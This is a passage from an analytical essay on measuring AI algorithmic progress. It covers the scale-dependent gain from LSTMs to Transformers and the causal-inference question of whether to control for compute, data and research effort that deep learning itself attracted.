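Gundlach and colleagues made the most careful measurement of such a gain, but for a later change from one neural network to another. In a revised version of their study of language models, they compared the Transformer with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier words in a passage.

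They trained both designs on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The models started at about 1.6 million weights and went up to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They scored each model by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss as an estimate of the part that no model could avoid.

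The remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring it down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. With these exponents, the formula for f(C) makes the gain grow as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Most other improvements did not behave this way. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from the Transformer, its exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089, and the refinements together were worth only a 1.33-fold gain. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time had suggested 3.55-fold. Removing one part from a system designed around it can reduce performance by more than the part originally added, so similar tests of AlexNet's components may overstate what each contributed.

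The measured and published gains multiply to the 3,360-fold total when extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at large scale. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain in log terms. At 10^16 FLOP, near the scale of the experiments, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

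The small-scale measurements are much more reliable than the extrapolation, which runs from about 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. But across these checks, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

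An advantage that grows with compute can look like a steady stream of inventions. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, a gain proportional to C^0.28 rises by about 50 percent a year with no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not when measured against a standard Transformer. Similarly, part of the faster progress on ImageNet after 2012 could come from the single switch to convolutional networks, with extra compute widening their lead over the older methods.

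Nobody has published the matching experiment for vision, which would train both Fisher vectors and AlexNet on ImageNet at several scales. The experiment might not give a finite compute-equivalent gain, because Fisher vectors could level off at a higher error than AlexNet's, and then no amount of compute would let them match it.

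## Should one control for inputs that deep learning itself attracted?

Whether to control for these inputs depends on what one wants to know. To learn whether deep learning was the better method at the same level of inputs, one has to control for them. To learn how much the switch to deep learning changed benchmark records in total, one should remove only the growth in inputs that would have happened without the switch. Nobody seems to have measured how large that growth was.

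### The case against controlling for inputs

The objection to controlling for inputs is that deep learning's early successes drew money, processors and researchers into the field, and that these extra inputs lowered error rates further. If so, holding inputs fixed removes some of the improvement that deep learning caused, and an analyst who treats the remainder as deep learning's whole effect underestimates it.

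AlexNet's win probably drew people in, since 24 teams took part in the 2013 contest, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The claim that deep learning attracted its own inputs is weaker for compute, which began to grow faster around 2010, two years before AlexNet. AlexNet cannot have caused that change, although earlier successes of neural networks may have.

In computer Go, a new method that did not use deep learning attracted more hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso report that the developers of the program MoGo adopted Monte Carlo tree search after it appeared in 2006, and ran the program on supercomputers in 2008. The cost of the hardware used for Go programs rose sharply then and reached a new peak in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

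Error rates usually fall when researchers add data or compute to a fixed design in experiments, so there is little doubt that extra inputs lower them. The disagreement is about whether an analyst should subtract that improvement.

### Direct and total effects

On this argument, the adoption of deep learning affects the benchmark record both directly and by changing inputs, which in turn affect the record. Inputs are then a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. The direct effect of deep learning is the part that does not pass through inputs, and the total effect includes both parts.

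*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains that controlling for a mediator blocks the effect that passes through it. Doing so biases an estimate of the total effect, a problem the paper calls overcontrol bias.

The earlier worked example for ImageNet shows how much this could matter. The yearly improvement in log error rose by 0.42 after 2012. With an elasticity of 0.154, faster growth in compute explained 0.165 of that and left 0.255. If deep learning caused a share s of the faster growth in compute, its total effect is

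total effect = 0.255 + 0.165 × s

| Share of the faster compute growth that deep learning caused | Direct effect | Effect through compute | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Half | 0.255 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| All | 0.255 | 0.165 | 0.42 |

The total effect is the unadjusted 0.42 only if compute would have kept growing at its old pace without deep learning, and the adjusted 0.255 only if compute would have sped up just as much anyway. The example ignores data and research effort, and attributes to deep learning everything that compute doesn't explain.

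Economists face this problem when they study schooling. In *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of their 2009 textbook, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke ask how much a college degree raises earnings. A degree helps people enter better-paid occupations, so comparing graduates with non-graduates in the same occupation leaves out one of the main ways college raises earnings. In their data on 2,434 American men, each extra year of schooling was associated with an increase of 0.087 in log wages after controlling for family background and a test score. Adding controls for occupation reduced this to 0.066.

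Angrist and Pischke say it is wrong to read 0.066 as the part of the effect that occupation doesn't explain. Someone who gets a white-collar job without a degree is probably unusually able, so a comparison within white-collar jobs compares ordinary graduates with exceptional non-graduates. The difference in pay therefore reflects who ended up in each group as well as the effect of college.

### When the adjusted estimate is the right one

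The usual reply to the objection is that the adjusted estimate is meant to measure what changed at given inputs, not the total effect. Cinelli and colleagues call this the controlled direct effect, the change in the outcome when one changes the cause and holds the mediator fixed. They agree that controlling for the mediator is appropriate if this is the effect of interest.

A laboratory choosing between two methods on a fixed budget needs the direct effect. So does someone forecasting what will happen if compute stops growing, because a benefit that came only from attracting more processors would stop growing too. The direct effect is also the right measure of whether deep learning was a new method that made better use of the same resources. But a historian who asks how good image recognition would have been in 2015 without neural networks needs the total effect, because the field might then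 have attracted less money and fewer people.

The direct effect can depend on the level of inputs. In the earlier example of two methods with different elasticities, switching methods lowered log error by 0.18 at the starting level of compute and by 0.64 at a hundred times that level. Researchers who report an adjusted estimate should therefore specify whether they hold inputs at their 2010 or 2015 level.

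Holding inputs fixed in a regression is also harder than the reply suggests. Suppose skilled teams attract more compute and also get better results from a given amount of it. Skill is then a hidden common cause of inputs and results. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for the mediator, here the inputs, then creates a false association between the method and the hidden cause, which biases the estimate of the method's direct effect.

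Their example from medicine is the birth-weight paradox. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of dying than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship reverses. A plausible explanation is that low weight in non-smokers' babies must have some other cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

Something similar could happen with compute. A team that used an older method but as much compute as a typical deep learning team was probably exceptional in some way, so comparing the two at equal compute would make the older method look better than it was. Cinelli and colleagues' formula gives a rough size for this bias. Suppose that each standard deviation of adoption raises inputs by 0.5 standard deviations, and that skill raises both inputs and results equally strongly. If we controlled for inputs, a method with no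 direct effect would then appear to make results worse by 0.17 standard deviations.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets how much compute each method gets, so it doesn't depend on the team's reputation. Tests such as Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with Transformers are therefore better for estimating the direct effect than a regression on published systems.

### Processors and images that came before AlexNet

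Leaving inputs out altogether can cause an error in the opposite direction. Nvidia released CUDA in 2006 and Li published ImageNet in 2009, both before AlexNet. Cheap graphics processors and a large set of labelled images made AlexNet possible, and they might also have improved image recognition by other routes. In the diagram, both have arrows to the adoption of deep learning and to the inputs that teams used. Omitting them credits deep learning with any improvements they would have produced without it.

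Cinelli and colleagues call a variable like this a common cause, and it is normally a good control. Angrist and Pischke's rule of thumb is that variables fixed before the cause of interest are generally safe to include. By this rule, an analyst should control for the processors and images available before 2012 but be more careful about controlling for the compute and participation that followed.

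Some of the growth in training compute after 2012 came from chips that would have improved anyway, and some came from people spending more because neural networks were working. Angrist and Pischke discuss a similar problem in estimating the effect of schooling when the only available test of ability was taken after people finished school. If the test score is left out, the estimate includes the effect of natural ability. Controlling for the score removes some of schooling's own effect, because schooling raises test scores. Under their assumptions, the true effect lies between the two estimates.

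The total effect on ImageNet could likewise lie between the estimates of 0.255 and 0.42, but only if deep learning caused some but not all of the faster growth in compute and the elasticity is about right. If the elasticity were only 0.07, the lower estimate would rise to about 0.35.

One way to narrow the bracket is to control for the inputs a team could have bought rather than those it used. Before 2012, researchers' choice of method had little influence on how much computing a thousand dollars would buy. If ordinary chips kept improving at a steady rate, this control would barely alter the estimated slope change, because a steady trend cannot explain a change of pace. The arrival of programmable graphics processors was more like a one-time increase in affordable computing, so controlling for it would mainly reduce the estimated jump in 2012. But this control would miss any increase in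 spending unrelated to deep learning.

Timing matters for research effort too, because results also affect inputs, which economists call reverse causation. The number of teams in 2013 was partly a consequence of AlexNet's record result in 2012. An analyst who smoothed participation by averaging neighbouring years would therefore be using a consequence of AlexNet's win to explain the win. Counting only the people and resources in place before each contest avoids this mistake.

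### Better algorithms and larger budgets

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill argues that laboratories also choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are, which they learn from small experiments. Studies that use the calendar year as a proxy for algorithm quality assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. If some have better algorithms than others, and this affects how much data or compute they use, the regression wrongly attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to those inputs.

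Whitfill works through a simplified model of language-model training in which only data limits performance. His result can be written as

estimated progress = (r − k × g) / (1 + k)

Here r is the true yearly progress in data efficiency and g is the yearly growth in data, both in log units. The number k is how much hidden algorithm quality rises when a laboratory uses one log unit more data than is usual for that year. If k is zero, the estimate is correct. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, k is positive and the estimate is too low, because the regression attributes some of the effect of their algorithms to data. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, k is negative and the estimate is too high.

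Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations at each of several correlations between hidden quality and data, using the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. He set true progress at 45 percent a year. The average estimate was 16.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5. He warns against taking the sizes of these errors too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary.

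The direction of this bias is easy to get wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill for the claim that correcting it may cut estimated progress in language models by about an order of magnitude. That would require better algorithms to be paired with smaller datasets. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest budgets, which seems more likely, progress has been faster than the studies suggest.

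Whitfill suspects an overestimate because two estimates of the elasticity of data differ widely. Experiments with fixed algorithms found about 0.37, whereas the observational study found about 0.04. Since progress is the yearly trend divided by this elasticity, a value nine times too low would make progress look nine times too fast. He calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The observational study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

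His own formula suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. An elasticity of 0.04 instead of 0.37 implies that k is −0.89, which would inflate the yearly trend as well as shrink the elasticity. Language datasets grew by about 66 percent a year in Epoch AI's earlier series, so g is about 0.51. The observational estimate of progress was about 0.9. With these figures, the formula gives a true rate of about −0.35, meaning that data efficiency fell by about 30 percent a year. Such a decline is very hard to believe, so most of the ninefold correction probably has some other explanation, at least in this simplified model.

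A regression on benchmark records could be biased in either direction. Well-funded teams probably have better designs on average, which would make the regression overstate the effect of compute. But a system can set a record through either an unusually good design or an unusually large amount of compute, so among record holders, better designs may go with less compute even if the opposite is true in the field as a whole. GoogLeNet, which won in 2014 with about an eighth of the runner-up's compute, fits this pattern. A regression on records alone could then understate the effect of compute.

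The borrowed elasticity of 0.154 has a related weakness because it comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which was designed to measure algorithmic progress and controlled for compute so that its growth would not distort the result. Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables*, argue that the coefficients of such controls are unlikely to measure causal effects. Even a regression that estimated algorithmic progress well could therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that estimates of software progress rest on limited observational data and "dubious statistical assumptions".

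### Inputs measured with error

Errors in measuring compute usually make compute look less important than it was. If a system's estimated compute is too high by chance, its result will look poor for that amount of compute, and if the estimate is too low, its result will look good. Both errors flatten the line that relates compute to performance.

In a regression that includes time trends, the estimated elasticity shrinks by the factor V/(V + E). V is the variance of log compute around its trend, and E is the variance of the measurement errors, which the formula assumes are random. A typical departure from the trend by a factor of 3 gives these results:

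| Typical error in the compute estimates | Estimated elasticity as a share of the true one (percent) |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 72 |
| Factor of 3 | 50 |
| Factor of 10 | 19 |

The estimates are much less precise for pre-2012 systems, so compute could appear to matter much less in those years even if its real effect never changed. An analyst might mistake this for evidence that deep learning made better use of compute, as the complements account predicts.

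Some of the figures are very rough. When Thompson, Ge and Manso compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, they didn't know exactly how many processors AlphaGo had used. They counted each of its chips as 16 processors, as in Deep Blue, which gave a total of about 36,000. They acknowledge that this may be far too low, because a single specialised Google chip contains about 65,000 multiplying units.

Measurement error also changes what an adjusted estimate means. According to Cinelli and colleagues, controlling for a noisy measure of a mediator blocks only part of the effect that passes through the mediator. If true compute has a correlation of 0.8 with the adoption of deep learning and 0.7 with measured compute, then by their formula the adjusted estimate would still include 74 percent of deep learning's effect through compute, so it would be neither the direct effect nor the total effect.

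### Evidence from experiments and spending

Thompson, Ge and Manso accept that a causal reading of their regressions for chess, Go and other fields would normally require a natural experiment. They rely instead on tests that people in those fields run before buying hardware. The American weather agency NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours to see whether twice the computing power would help, then use the results as part of its case for funding a larger computer. The authors suggest that chess after 1997 may be an exception, because hardware costs fell and developers may have taken less care to show that more computing would help.

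However, the way NOAA buys hardware may add to the reasons to suspect Whitfill's kind of bias. If the agency funds a larger computer only after tests show that a new forecasting method can use one, then computing power rises when methods improve. A regression without a measure of methods attributes all of the resulting gain to computing power.

Thompson, Ge and Manso also argue that organisations would not have paid for ever larger computers without a benefit, since they could have bought newer machines of the same power for less. But this spending is weak evidence of what they would have bought without better methods. MoGo's developers sought out supercomputers after they had adopted a better search method. This suggests they expected the extra hardware to help, but not that they would have wanted it with the old method.

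### What could separate cause from consequence?

Whitfill suggests that researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or find an instrument, which is something that affects results only by changing compute. He doesn't try either approach. The history of deep learning offers several possible natural experiments, but no study of benchmark records appears to have used them in a regression that separates method from inputs.

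The price of graphics processors is an appealing source of outside variation in compute because demand from video gamers drove it in the early years. A fall in the price gave researchers more compute for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. But it also made neural networks more attractive than methods that ran poorly on these chips, so the price alone cannot separate the effect of more compute from the effect of changing methods. It could be more useful for comparing neural networks with each other, where the method stays roughly the same, and this would give a better estimate of the elasticity of compute. Later prices are less suitable because AI companies became major buyers.

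**The release of ImageNet** in 2009 was also independent of AlexNet's success. Teams used the dataset in two contests before AlexNet without a large fall in error, which suggests that the images alone were not enough. We can learn little else from the release date, because everyone received the same images at the same time and the benchmark has no earlier results. A better test would compare recognition tasks that gained a large labelled dataset early with similar tasks that gained one late.

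Sevilla and colleagues' comparison of starting dates suggests that compute growth accelerated before AlexNet, though AlexNet's win may have kept the acceleration going. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether earlier neural networks attracted the extra compute.

Fields adopted deep learning at different times, which probably offers the best chance of separating its effect from changes that affected all of computing. Leading speech laboratories adopted it between 2009 and early 2012, image recognition in 2012, Go programs a few years later, and Stockfish in 2020. One could compare the change in a field that had just adopted deep learning with the change over the same years in fields that had not. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that helped all the fields equally, such as cheaper chips. One can make the comparison informally with chess, which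 showed no large jump in 2012, when image recognition adopted deep learning.

However, fields didn't adopt deep learning at random. Researchers tend to switch when neural networks begin to win in their field, so the adoption date partly reflects success, and comparing progress before and after it will exaggerate the effect. Progress in one field can also spill over to another, as when people trained in computer vision move on to Go. The fields' scores are also on different scales, and there are only a few fields to compare.

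Even a perfect comparison of this kind would estimate the total effect, because adopting deep learning usually brought more compute and more people. Controlling for those inputs to isolate the direct effect would bring back the problem of hidden common causes. Experiments at fixed levels of compute can estimate the direct effect with less risk of this problem, but they cannot show how much less money and compute the field would have attracted if it had kept its older methods.
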